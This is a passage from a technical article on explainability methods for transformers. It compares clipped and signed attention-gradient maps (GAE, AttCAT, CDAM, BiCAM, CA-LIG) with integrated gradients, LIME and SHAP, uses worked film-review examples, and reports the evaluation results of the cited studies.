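a_ij × b_i p_j = c_ij

This is already the complete contribution of the path, with the correct sign. The gradient with respect to b_i is Σ_j a_ij p_j, so the product in layer 2 is

b_i × Σ_j a_ij p_j = Σ_j c_ij

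which is everything that passes through position i. Multiplying the layers without clipping gives word j the value c_ij × Σ_k c_ik for this path, when the right answer was c_ij.

Suppose two words reach the score through position i, one contributing −0.5 and the other +0.1. The product for position i in layer 2 is then −0.4, and the methods of combining layers give these results:

| | Correct contribution | Multiplying signed layers | Multiplying clipped layers | Adding signed layers |
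|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | −0.5 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Second word | +0.1 | −0.04 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Token at position i | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Multiplying the signed layers makes the opposing word seem to support the class and the supporting word seem to oppose it. If only one word passed through position i, both layers would have the same product c, and the result would be c², which can't be negative.

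Clipping removes the false support for the first word. In GAE, a path can add to the map only if its products are positive in every layer, so an opposing path can't appear as a supporting one in this simple network. But clipping also removes the second word's real support, because that word shares a position with a stronger opposing word. Clipping is less effective at preventing false support in Transformer Attribution, where relevance values can be negative too. A negative relevance times a negative gradient is positive, so clipping keeps it.

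Adding the layers keeps the signs of both words, but it counts the same contribution once in each layer. It also gives position i −0.4 for content that it only passed on, so the token originally at that position looks like opposing evidence. The sum must also include every row of each table, because the −0.5 is in the row of position i, and someone who read only the classification token's row in layer 1 would miss it. Grad-SAM's average includes every position.

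GradToken avoids the double counting in another way. It takes signs only from the last layer and spreads them over the patches using attention values that are never negative. This assumes that lower layers pass content on without reversing its effect. Double counting can't be why clipping helped Grad-SAM, LeGrad or GradToken, since none of them multiplies signed values from different layers.

How much double counting would matter in GAE without clipping depends on the size of the products. With residual connections, two layers give

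(I + Ā_2)(I + Ā_1) = I + Ā_1 + Ā_2 + Ā_2Ā_1

and only the last term counts signs twice. Each of its entries is a sum over all positions, so what matters is the total size of a row, not of a single entry. If the absolute values in every row of Ā_1 and Ā_2 add up to about 0.01, those in a row of Ā_2Ā_1 add up to at most about 0.0001, and GAE does little more than add up the layers. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients usually does make the values small. But the balance also depends on the scale of the class scores. If we multiply all the logits by 10, the same class still wins, but Ā_1 and Ā_2 grow tenfold and Ā_2Ā_1 a hundredfold. Longer paths then count for more in the map, with or without clipping.

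### Dividing a signed row by its sum

One way to fix the problem of scale is to divide each row by its sum, so that its entries become shares again. GAE does this in models where text and image tokens attend to each other, to give equal weight to a token's own content and the content it received. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does it in every layer and also estimates how much weight the residual connection should get, instead of treating it as equal to attention. Both methods clip negative products to zero before dividing, so a row's sum is small only if all its entries are small.

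A signed row can have large entries that sum to nearly zero. In the film review from the previous section, the products for "great", "awful" and "film" are +1.00, −0.90 and +0.02. They sum to 0.12, and dividing by this gives about +8.3, −7.5 and +0.2. If the push of "awful" changes from −3 to −3.5, its product becomes −1.05, the sum becomes −0.03, and the normalized row becomes about −33.3, +35.0 and −0.7. This reverses every sign and makes "awful" the strongest reason to call the review positive. If negative products are set to zero first, the shares are about 0.98, 0 and 0.02 in both cases.

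Chefer and colleagues met the same difficulty when they divided relevance between the two branches of a residual connection. In their example, the branches carry eᵃ and 1 − eᵃ, which always sum to 1. With a = 10, the relevance values are about 22,026 and −22,025. These have the correct sum but are far too large to interpret, so Chefer and colleagues added a normalization step that limits the total relevance for each branch.

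Dividing by the sum of the absolute values is safer because this divisor is always positive, so no sign can flip. The film review's values become +0.52, −0.47 and +0.01. This scaling makes signed rows comparable between layers, but multiplying them would still count the signs twice.

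## What changes when the negative values are kept?

Several methods leave out the clipping step, so their maps can show opposing inputs as well as supporting ones. AttCAT (2022) and CDAM (2023) take their signs from the tokens' vectors, while two 2026 papers keep the sign of the attention-gradient product. Keeping the negative values helps most when an input contains evidence for two rival classes, and helps less or does harm when a picture shows a single object. The meaning of a negative value depends on whether the user explains one class score or the difference between two.

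### AttCAT and CDAM

Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT* (2022), start from the vector h_i that a layer outputs for token i. They multiply it by the gradient of the class score with respect to that vector, weight the result by the token's attention weight α_i, average over heads and add up the layers:

AttCAT_i = Σ_layers mean over heads of α_i (h_i · ∇h_i)

The sign comes from h_i · ∇h_i, which estimates how much setting the token's whole vector to zero would lower the score. For the sentence "i do not like this movie" and the class "negative", "not" gets +0.72 and "like" gets −0.37, as a reader would expect. But "this" gets −0.27 and "movie" gets −0.14, and it is hard to see why either word should count against that class. Multiplying the layers instead of adding them gave values that all rounded to zero for this sentence.

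In removal tests on BERT, AttCAT usually beat the methods that clip negative values. On IMDB reviews, deleting its top-ranked words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.528 on average, compared with 0.421 for Transformer Attribution and 0.310 for Grad-SAM. These tests measure how well a method ranks words, not whether each word's score has the correct sign.

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, apply a similar formula to images, but only in the last attention layer. If T_i is the normalized vector of patch i as it enters that layer, and s is the class score, CDAM gives the patch

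S_i = Σ_j T_ij ∂s/∂T_ij

In their experiments, patches with no attention always got a score of zero, and Brocki and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this. The softmax derivative provides one. A patch's vector affects the classification token through its value and through its key. For one head whose keys and values have no constant terms, the two effects add up to

S_i = A_i∇A_i + e_i A_i(∇A_i − Σ_k A_k∇A_k)

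where e_i is the match score. Both terms contain A_i, so both vanish when the attention does. The first term is the attention-gradient product and the second is the gradient before the softmax, multiplied by the match score. If the second term is large, CDAM's sign can differ from the product's.

Brocki and colleagues compared CDAM with GAE on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that contain more than one kind of object. They blurred the pixels in the order each map ranked them, once starting from the lowest-ranked and once from the highest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the class score. A larger area means a better ranking. With maps for the correct class, the two methods were about equal (632 for CDAM and 643 for GAE). With maps for the other object in the picture, the area fell to 350 for GAE, still more than half its value for the correct class. For CDAM it fell to −107,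 a slightly reversed ranking, which makes sense if patches that support one object oppose the other. On 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, however, GAE scored much higher than CDAM (957 to 623).

### BiCAM in three steps

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, published a signed method for vision transformers in March 2026. They call it BiCAM, for bidirectional class activation mapping, and it works like this:

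1. In each of the last two thirds of the layers (8 out of 12 in the main model), take the classification token's match scores e_j in every head. Divide them by a temperature of 2 and apply the softmax, which gives softened weights α_j. Also take the values v_j.
2. Run a backward pass from the class score to the head's output o for the classification token, which gives ∂s/∂o.
3. For each patch, multiply v_j · ∂s/∂o by α_j, and add up the results over heads and layers without clipping:

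mask_j = Σ_layers Σ_heads α_j (v_j · ∂s/∂o)

By the chain rule, v_j · ∂s/∂o equals ∇A_j, so the mask is the sum of α_j∇A_j. At a temperature of 1, α_j equals A_j, and BiCAM equals the signed attention-gradient product for the classification token's row. Su and Luo present BiCAM as a relative of Grad-CAM and never compute a gradient with respect to attention, but their method gives the same values.

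The temperature changes only the explanation, because the network still runs with ordinary attention. Halving the match scores has the same effect as taking the square root of each attention weight and rescaling, which raises small weights and lowers large ones. In the film review, the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. The values for "great", "awful" and "film" change from +1.00, −0.90 and +0.02 to +0.83, −0.97 and +0.03. The signs stay the same, but "awful" now outweighs "great", and the three values sum to −0.11 although the class score is still +0.12.

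With several heads, the temperature can also reverse a patch's sign. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.64 and a gradient of +1 in one head, and a weight of 0.04 and a gradient of −10 in another. Its products, +0.64 and −0.40, add up to +0.24. If the rest of each head's attention goes to one other patch, softening the attention changes 0.64 to 0.57 and 0.04 to 0.17, and the total becomes −1.12.

BiCAM adds layers together, which avoids multiplying their signs but can credit a patch for content that it only passed on. Su and Luo also caution that a negative value describes the effect of very small changes to the network's current state, not what would happen if the patch were absent.

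### Did the negative values improve BiCAM?

Su and Luo compared BiCAM with AGCAM, which clips negative gradients, on VOC and COCO pictures containing two classes. They masked the 196 patches of each picture one at a time, in both orders, and subtracted one area under the curve from the other.

| Pictures | Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Difference |
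|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |
| ImageNet | AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| VOC | BiCAM | 0.931 | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| VOC | AGCAM | 0.928 | 0.501 | 0.427 |
| COCO | BiCAM | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.441 |
| COCO | AGCAM | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.414 |

BiCAM has the larger difference on all three datasets. If this advantage arose because its negative values correctly mark opposing patches, it should appear mainly when the least relevant patches, which have the most negative values, go first. However, on VOC and COCO, about nine tenths of the advantage comes from the order in which the strongest supporting patches go first. The two methods also differ in the layers they use and in how they treat the match scores, and Su and Luo did not test BiCAM with clipping. The comparison therefore supports BiCAM as a whole but provides little evidence about whether its signs are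 correct.

Su and Luo also checked where the negative values fall, using intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and an object's outline divided by the total area they cover. The positive values overlapped with the target object slightly better than AGCAM's (0.370 against 0.356 on VOC, and 0.297 against 0.281 on COCO). The negative values overlapped less well with the other objects, at 0.259 on VOC and only 0.114 on COCO. Su and Luo think the negative values still capture competing regions rather than noise, and suggest that models learn weaker representations of things that are not the target. But they give no chance level for comparison. Another object also doesn't have to lower the target's score, so some of the poor overlap may come from the measure rather than the map.

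The IoU depends heavily on the settings, as these results for VOC show:

| Temperature | Layers used | IoU (positive values) | Difference in the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last 8 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| 2 | Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 3 | Last 8 | 0.206 | 0.490 |
| 2 | All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| 2 | Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| 2 | Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |

Only the combination of temperature and layers that Su and Luo chose beats AGCAM's IoU of 0.356, and they chose it using VOC, one of the datasets they report. A temperature of 3 or all 12 layers would have scored better on the removal test. To calculate the IoU, they rescale each map from 0 to 1 and keep values above 0.5, so a map with a few sharp peaks loses most of the object. The removal test uses only the order of the patches, and its scores barely change between temperatures. The plain attention-gradient product, at a temperature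 of 1, therefore gives poor outlines but ranks patches almost as well.

Clipping also gave better outlines in *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, March 2026), which uses the gradients of the attention weights to explain models that generate text about images. In the model LLaVA, clipping raised the IoU from 24.54% to 33.05% with the gradients of the last layer, and from 31.56% to 36.34% with those of all layers. The gains were much smaller in two other models, 0.65 points in PaliGemma and 2 points in Florence-2. As with GradToken, these results don't show whether the discarded values were correct, but keeping them doesn't help someone who only wants to find the object.

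Su and Luo propose another use for the negative values, detecting pictures that an attacker has subtly altered to mislead the network. They divide the sum of a map's positive values by the absolute sum of its negative ones. Three kinds of attack raised this ratio by 0.46 to 0.79 on average, and the change identified altered pictures with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they define the change relative to the clean version of the same picture, which a defender would not normally have.

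### GAE with positive, absolute and complete gradients

Cui and colleagues asked in May 2026 why GAE's clipping had become standard, and compared three versions of the matrix that it builds in each layer:

- positive gradient (GAE itself): I + mean over heads of (∇A)⁺ ⊙ A
- absolute gradient: I + mean over heads of |∇A| ⊙ A
- complete gradient: I + mean over heads of ∇A ⊙ A

All three multiply the layers' matrices together, so using the complete gradient can double-count signs unless its products are small. Cui and colleagues don't discuss this.

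The absolute gradient highlighted the objects that the network had learned and ignored the background, but it did not separate one class from another. The complete gradient worked well on pictures with two objects. For the class "zebra" in a picture of a zebra and an elephant, it gave the zebra positive values and the elephant negative ones, whereas GAE often gave some positive values to the second animal. Cui and colleagues explain that if the network could change only its attention, it would lower the zebra score fastest by moving attention from the zebra to the elephant, so the gradients have opposite signs in the two places. To check this, they changed only the attention maps, step by step, to lower the zebra score. The positive region gradually moved from the zebra to the elephant.

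On pictures with one object, the complete gradient often covered only part of the object and sometimes favored the background. Cui and colleagues argue that all 1,000 class scores depend on the same region in such a picture, so attention can't shift to a competing object, and the other 999 classes together pull it in a direction that is hard to interpret. The formula can't literally compute this, because the gradient of the "snail" score contains no terms for the other classes. But training rewards differences between class scores, so the snail score may respond mainly to what distinguishes a snail from similar animals. In Cui and colleagues' example, the map highlights where the snail's head meets its shell, which they identify as the clearest difference from a conch or a slug.

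They fix this by attaching a picture of something else, such as a zebra, as a contrast class. The map then has positive values across the whole snail and negative values on the zebra. This outlines the snail better, but the map now explains a different input, because the network also processes the zebra's patches, which can change the attention weights and gradients everywhere.

Cui and colleagues tested the repair on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, each joined to the same picture of a zebra. They left out pictures that already showed zebras, and they computed the maps for the original picture's label. When they masked the most relevant patches first, the complete gradient and GAE gave very similar results. When they masked the least relevant first, the complete gradient was clearly better in both the base and the large vision transformer. The zebra's patches had the most negative values, so they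 were masked first, and the network initially recognized the original object more often than it had before masking.

That increase is direct evidence that the negative values marked patches that were hurting recognition. But the test is easy, because every picture contains a large, known competing object, and any method that ranked the zebra last would gain the same advantage. The test doesn't show that negative values are correct within an ordinary picture of one object. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, negative values made LeGrad's maps worse, and CDAM performed worse than GAE.

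Signed maps existed before the two 2026 papers that present them as new. Su and Luo write that existing methods produce only positive attributions, and Cui and colleagues call their study the first to assign positive and negative attention at the same time. But AttCAT produced signed scores for text in 2022, and CDAM produced signed maps for vision transformers in 2023. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (January 2025), Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge also removed the clipping from a gradient-weighted rollout, and the result is nearly the same calculation as the complete gradient.

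### Opposed to what?

In the zebra test, the maps explain the original class's score, but the model recognizes that class only if its score is the highest. Masking the zebra can make the original class rank first just by lowering the zebra score. An input can therefore oppose a class either by lowering that class's score or by raising another class's score more than it raises that one.

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that an input's effect on a class's score can easily differ from its effect on that class's probability. In a linear classifier, adding the same amount to one input's coefficient for every class shifts all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the input's attribution for each class. In the film review, "film" contributes +0.02 to the score for "positive" and −0.02 to the score for "negative". Suppose the word also changed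 both scores by −0.3 per unit of attention. With an attention weight of 0.2, its contributions would become −0.04 and −0.08, so it would seem to oppose both classes. The probabilities would stay the same, and the difference between the two contributions would still be +0.04 in favor of "positive".

Wang and Wang therefore subtract a weighted average of the other classes' attributions, with more weight for the classes that the model considers more likely. For gradients, this is equivalent to explaining the probability p_t of class t instead of its score:

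∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)(∇s_t − Σ_r α_r∇s_r)

The sum is over all classes other than t, and α_r is class r's share of the probability not assigned to t. The factor in front is positive, so it affects the size of the values but not their signs.

In one example, a convolutional network assigned a picture of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.731 for northern fulmar and 0.221 for albatross. If the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as negative for the albatross score had opposed the albatross, blurring them should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell to 0.013. Blurring the pixels that the contrast marked as negative raised the probability from 0.221 to 0.835.

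Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern over many bird pictures in which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as negative for that second class and blurred the rest, which should have lowered the class's share of the top two classes' combined probability. With maps for the class score, the share rose from 0.288 to 0.402, while with contrastive maps it fell to 0.199. They point out that contrastive maps were bound to do better here, because the test measures the same probability that those maps explain. This is a fair reason not to treat the result as proof of a better method, but class-score maps remain a poor guide to why the model preferred one bird to another.

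They also tried the contrast on a vision transformer trained on pictures of food, using attention-gradient products without clipping, and judged the maps by eye. For a picture to which the model gave about equal probabilities of pad thai and rice, the contrastive map was more detailed than the ordinary one. For a picture with one dominant class and many unlikely ones, the two maps looked much alike.

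Cui and colleagues let the user name the rival. They take the gradient of (s₁ − s₂)/s₁, where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of two chosen classes, and regard the plain difference s₁ − s₂ as an acceptable alternative. The two can give different signs, because the divisor also depends on the attention weights:

∇[(s₁ − s₂)/s₁] = [(s₂/s₁)∇s₁ − ∇s₂] / s₁

If both scores are positive and nearly equal, this is close to the gradient of the difference, divided by s₁. If s₂ is close to zero, evidence for the first class almost disappears from the map. If s₂ is negative while s₁ is positive, that evidence appears with the wrong sign. The plain difference avoids both problems.

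Given two classes, the method can show which parts of a single object favor each one, without a second picture. Cui and colleagues used it on an ImageNet picture labeled "kite" (the bird of prey), which the model classified as a bald eagle. The map assigned the white head, the eagle's best-known feature, to "kite". They then found many pictures of bald eagles in the "kite" class of the training data. These mislabeled pictures are independent evidence for this reading of the map, but a single case can't show how often such maps lead to a real error in the data.

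## How do these maps compare with integrated gradients?

Integrated gradients is a widely used method for giving signed scores to the inputs of a neural network. It adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, and its scores sum to the difference between the two outputs. An attention-gradient product takes the attention weights as given and divides the class score among them, while integrated gradients also counts how a word changes its own weight and those of other words. The two methods agree on all three signs in the film review, but they can disagree about a word that receives a lot of attention but passes on little content.

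### From gradient times input to integrated gradients

In a linear model, people often explain a prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. In a network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient, which gives the method called gradient times input:

GI_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

F is the class score and x_i is one input number. For text, x_i is one coordinate of a token's vector, and the token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. The attention-gradient product has the same form, with an attention weight in place of x_i.

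Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider gradient times input a reasonable starting point. But it uses the gradient at a single point, and it can give zero to a feature that clearly changed the output if the output has levelled off there. They proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

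IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The baseline stands for the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image, or vectors of zeros for a text. A vector of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, but they justify using it by noting that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

The scores add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness:

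Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

The equality follows from the chain rule. If g(α) is the output at point α on the line, then g′(α) is the sum over all inputs of (x_i − x′_i) times the gradient with respect to x_i at that point. Integrating this sum term by term from 0 to 1 gives the left-hand side, and integrating g′ over the same range gives g(1) − g(0), which is the right-hand side.

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. A score of −0.5 is then one term in a sum that equals the difference in output between the input and the baseline. However, completeness fixes only the total, so a method that credited the first word of every text with the whole difference would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further requirements, including implementation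 invariance, which requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

The attention-gradient product fails this requirement. Moving a constant from the values to the final step left every output of the film-review classifier unchanged, but the product for "film" went from +0.02 to −0.01. Integrated gradients would not change, because the method uses only gradients of the output with respect to the input.

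### The film review with a zero baseline

We have taken the review's attention weights as given so far, but to calculate integrated gradients we need to know how they depend on the words. Suppose the match scores of "great", "awful" and "film" are ln 2.5, ln 1.5 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose also that the classification token's query is fixed, and that each word's match score and push are proportional to its vector. The baseline sets all three vectors to zero, so the baseline's score is zero too.

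Each word now affects the score through both its value and its match score, like the patches in CDAM. Gradient times input is therefore the same two-part sum as in CDAM. With u_j for the push, e_j for the match score and s for the class score, it is

A_j u_j + e_j A_j(u_j − s)

For "great", this gives 1.00 + 0.916 × 0.94, or about 1.86. Integrated gradients averages the same two effects over the whole line:

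| Token | Attention-gradient product | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Part through the value | Part through the attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | +1.00 | +1.86 | +1.24 | +0.83 | +0.41 |
| awful | −0.90 | −1.28 | −1.15 | −0.96 | −0.19 |
| film | +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Sum | +0.12 | +0.60 | +0.12 | −0.10 | +0.22 |

Gradient times input sums to five times the real score because the score doesn't rise evenly along the line from the baseline to the input. Near the baseline, the three words get almost equal attention and their average push is −0.3, so the score falls at first. Halfway along the line, the score is about −0.05. Attention then shifts towards "great" and the score climbs. It climbs most steeply at the end, which is the only place where gradient times input measures the slope.

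With equal attention, this review would score −0.3. It counts as positive only because the head attends more to "great" than to "awful". In the last two columns, integrated gradients credits "great" with part of the effect of this difference. The products can't show this because they treat the attention weights as fixed.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes gradient times input as integrated gradients with a single step and a zero baseline. For the film review, one step gives a total of 0.60, four steps give 0.23 and 20 steps give 0.14. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value, and they advise checking the total and adding steps if it is off. The attention-gradient product has no such check in a deep network. Its sum equals the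 score here only because the model has one layer and its last step is linear.

The signs can differ when a word gets much attention but has no content. Suppose a review has two words, "great" with a push of +2 and a match score of 0, and "um" with a push of 0 and a match score of ln 3. "Um" gets three quarters of the attention, and the review's score is 0.5. The products of attention and gradient are +0.50 for "great" and 0 for "um". Integrated gradients gives +0.74 and −0.24, so it marks "um" as an opposing input. That seems right, because replacing "um" with the zero vector would double the review's score to 1. The gradient before the softmax, which also accounts for redistributed attention, is negative for "um" as well, at −0.375.

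### What each method can see in a deep network

For an attention weight in layer 3 of a transformer, the gradient accounts for everything that happens after layer 3, including changes in the attention weights of later layers. But the product of the weight and its gradient leaves out how the weight was computed. It doesn't include a word vector's role in determining the weight in layer 3, or its effect on the queries and keys of other words in layers 1 and 2. The product also leaves out the residual connection. GAE adds an identity matrix for that route, but this is a fixed allowance rather than a measured contribution.

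Integrated gradients starts from the input vectors, so it covers every route from a word to the output. In a recurrent network with attention, these routes include the memory cell and the recurrent state, which someone who looks only at attention misses. Sundararajan and colleagues used this as an argument against reading attention as attribution.

Feed-forward blocks add another complication in transformers. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) points out that they hold about two thirds of a layer's parameters in models such as BERT. A block processes each position separately, but the vector there already combines information from several words, and the block can strengthen one word's contribution and weaken another's. Kobayashi and colleagues added this effect to attention maps by applying integrated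 gradients, with a zero baseline, to the block's activation function. To measure how much the feed-forward networks rearranged the maps, they took 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after the networks. The average over layers was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Their maps are unsigned because they show the lengths of vectors.

Integrated gradients covers every route from a word to the output, but it gives a single total for each word, which doesn't show whether the effect came through a particular head or layer. It is the better method for measuring how "awful" affected the verdict, provided that the baseline makes sense, but finding out what a head did with "awful" requires the attention-gradient product or something like it.

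### The theorems of Lopardo and colleagues

Lopardo and colleagues worked out exactly how gradients and LIME relate to attention in a small classifier. Their classifier has one layer, like the film-review classifier, but averages the scores of several heads.

Their first theorem gives the gradient of the score with respect to the vector x_j of one token. In the notation used here, with W_V and W_K for the matrices that produce values and keys, it reads

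∂s/∂x_j = mean over heads of A_j [W_Vᵀw + (u_j − Σ_k A_k u_k) W_Kᵀq/√d]

The first term in the brackets is the route through the value, and the second is the route through the attention weight. Both have the factor A_j in front, which helps to explain why gradients and attention often correlate in simple networks, but the direction comes from the brackets. If a token's value is close to the weighted average of all the values, the second term disappears and the learned matrices in the first term decide the sign. The dot product of the whole expression with x_j is gradient times input, and its first term is then A_j u_j, the attention-gradient product. (Lopardo and colleagues don't discuss that product themselves.)

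The second theorem is about LIME, which here puts a marker for an unknown word in place of each word it removes. With many samples, the coefficient for a word in LIME's linear model is approximately

β_j ≈ 3/2 × mean over heads of (A_j u_j − A′_j u′_j)

where u′_j is the push of the marker at the same position, and A′_j is the attention it would get in a text made up entirely of markers. The leading term is again the attention-gradient product. LIME subtracts from it what the marker would have contributed, so the marker serves as a baseline, and a marker with a strong push of its own can reverse the sign for a weak word.

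The factor 3/2 is probably a mistake, but it doesn't affect signs or rankings. If the score were exactly linear in the presence of each word, a linear fit would have to return the true coefficients, so the factor would be 1. The proof treats every number of removed words as equally likely even given that word j survived, but a word is more likely to survive if few words were removed. Correcting this gives a factor of 1.

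Three different calculations thus share a leading term, which is a good reason to think the product measures something real in this classifier. The shared term also explains an example in which Lopardo and colleagues applied seven explanation methods to one review. All seven gave "questionable" high significance, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it lowered the score. The two versions of raw attention ranked "popular" first.

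It is less clear how far the result extends. The LIME theorem assumes that all the words are different and that the text fills only a small part of a long window, so that one word hardly affects how attention is divided. That would be badly wrong for the three-word film review, but Lopardo and colleagues report a good match on real reviews, including some with repeated words. The restriction to a single layer is more serious, because approximation errors can build up from layer to layer and the formulas no longer hold with nonlinear steps between layers.

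They did try a classifier with six layers and six heads. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's coefficients and the average attention in the first layer was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs. Because this single comparison used attention alone, it doesn't show whether the attention-gradient product is still the leading term in a deeper network, and I know of no reason to assume that it is.

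### Integrating over the attention weights

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied the idea of integrated gradients to the attention weights themselves. They take one layer, scale the tables of all its heads from zero up to their real values, and average the gradient along the way:

Attr(A_h) = A_h ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A_h dα

Integrated gradients applied to the attention weights with a single step is exactly A⊙∇A. This product is therefore the counterpart of gradient times input, with attention weights in place of inputs. By the same proof as before, the integrated values for all the heads of a layer sum to the difference between the real output and the output with that layer's attention switched off. In the film review, the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero attention to the actual weights, so the result is again +1.00, −0.90 and +0.02.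 Integration changes the result only if the computation after the attention weights is nonlinear, and it still doesn't explain where the weights come from.

Hao and colleagues used 20 steps on BERT, which took about a second for a text of 128 tokens. In their main test, removing the two highest-scoring heads in every layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while keeping only those two gave an accuracy of nearly 97%. They also compared their ranking of heads with an older one, which multiplies attention by the gradient of the training loss and takes the absolute value. With only 10% of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, was about 60% with their ranking and about 40% with the older one. This favors integration, but the rankings also differ in that Hao and colleagues score a head by its largest single entry, while the older method sums over all its entries.

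In another experiment, they took the word pairs with the highest values and inserted them into other texts. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of a pair cut the accuracy on one MNLI class from 82.87% to 0.8%. The large positive values evidently marked patterns that the model relies on too much. None of these experiments used the negative values. In the last layer, almost all connections between the classification token and the other tokens had positive values, so there was little opposing evidence there.

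### Joining integrated gradients to attention gradients

Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, combine the two approaches in a method called CA-LIG, published in February 2026. It works as follows:

1. In every layer, calculate integrated gradients for the tokens' internal vectors and add up the coordinates, which gives each token a signed relevance R.
2. Run a backward pass from the class score to get the attention gradients ∇A of every layer.
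3. Scale R, multiply ∇A by it, average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
4. Divide each row by its sum, multiply the matrices of all the layers, and split the result into a positive and a negative map.

Step 3 leaves out the attention weight and multiplies the gradient by the integrated gradient, so two negative values give a positive product. In the film review, "awful" has a gradient of −3 and an integrated gradient of −1.15, so the formula treats a word that opposes the verdict as support for it. Step 4 then multiplies signed layers, which can turn negatives into positives again, and divides by row sums that may be close to zero. Mersha and Kalita present the final map as showing supporting and opposing evidence, but the formulas give little reason to trust its signs.

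As a ranking, the map did well. Mersha and Kalita tested it on a vision transformer with pictures such as cats and dogs. They either added the highest-ranked patches to a blurred picture or deleted them from the original, 5% at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence:

| Method | Adding patches (higher is better) | Deleting patches (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
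| Grad-CAM | 0.424 | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.473 | 0.346 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.567 | 0.237 |
| CA-LIG | 0.617 | 0.215 |

Transformer Attribution, which uses attention gradients without integration, beat integrated gradients on both measures, so completeness evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking of patches. For text, Mersha and Kalita compared the highest-ranked words with words people marked as reasons, and CA-LIG again came first. That comparison measures plausibility, and neither it nor the patch test checks whether the signs are correct.

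### Cost and the choice of baseline

The methods differ greatly in cost. For a model with 12 layers, the approximate number of backward passes per explanation is:

| Method | Backward passes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-gradient product, GAE | 1 | Zero attention (implied) |
| Gradient times input | 1 | Zero input (implied) |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | Chosen by the user |
| Self-attention attribution | 240 (20 per layer) | Zero attention |
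| CA-LIG | 600 (50 per layer) | Zero vectors |

Highly nonlinear models need more steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. A computer can process many steps in one batch, so running time grows more slowly than the number of passes. Mersha and Kalita still recommend CA-LIG mainly for offline work such as audits.

The baseline affects the signs of the attributions as well as their sizes. Suppose the baseline for the film review uses a mildly positive filler word instead of zero vectors, with a match score of 0 and a push of +0.2. The baseline then scores 0.2, so the attributions must sum to 0.12 − 0.2 = −0.08. They are about +1.16 for "great", −1.21 for "awful" and −0.03 for "film". "Film" has changed sign because it is slightly less positive than the filler. This can happen to more than weak words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work in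 which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs for most features of the same input. An input that equals its baseline always gets an attribution of zero, so with a black baseline, black pixels can never count for or against a class.

Attention-gradient methods make this choice implicitly by comparing each weight with a baseline of zero. Equal attention to every word would be just as reasonable a baseline for a head. Moving the film review's weights from one third each to their real values gives scores of +0.33 for "great", +0.10 for "awful" and −0.01 for "film". "Awful" now supports the positive verdict because the head gives it slightly less attention than an equal share.

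## How do these maps compare with SHAP?

SHAP is a family of methods that remove an input from many combinations of inputs and average the resulting changes in output. Its values have signs and, like those of integrated gradients, add up to the difference between two outputs. In two of the three studies described below, attention-gradient maps ranked inputs about as well as SHAP or better, with a small fraction of the computation. None of the three studies checked the signs of individual inputs. In the film review, the methods agree on the signs of "great" and "awful", but the values, and the sign of "film", depend on what happens to the attention of an absent word.

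### The Shapley formula

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. If v(S) is the output when only the tokens in the set S are present, the Shapley value of token i among n tokens is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

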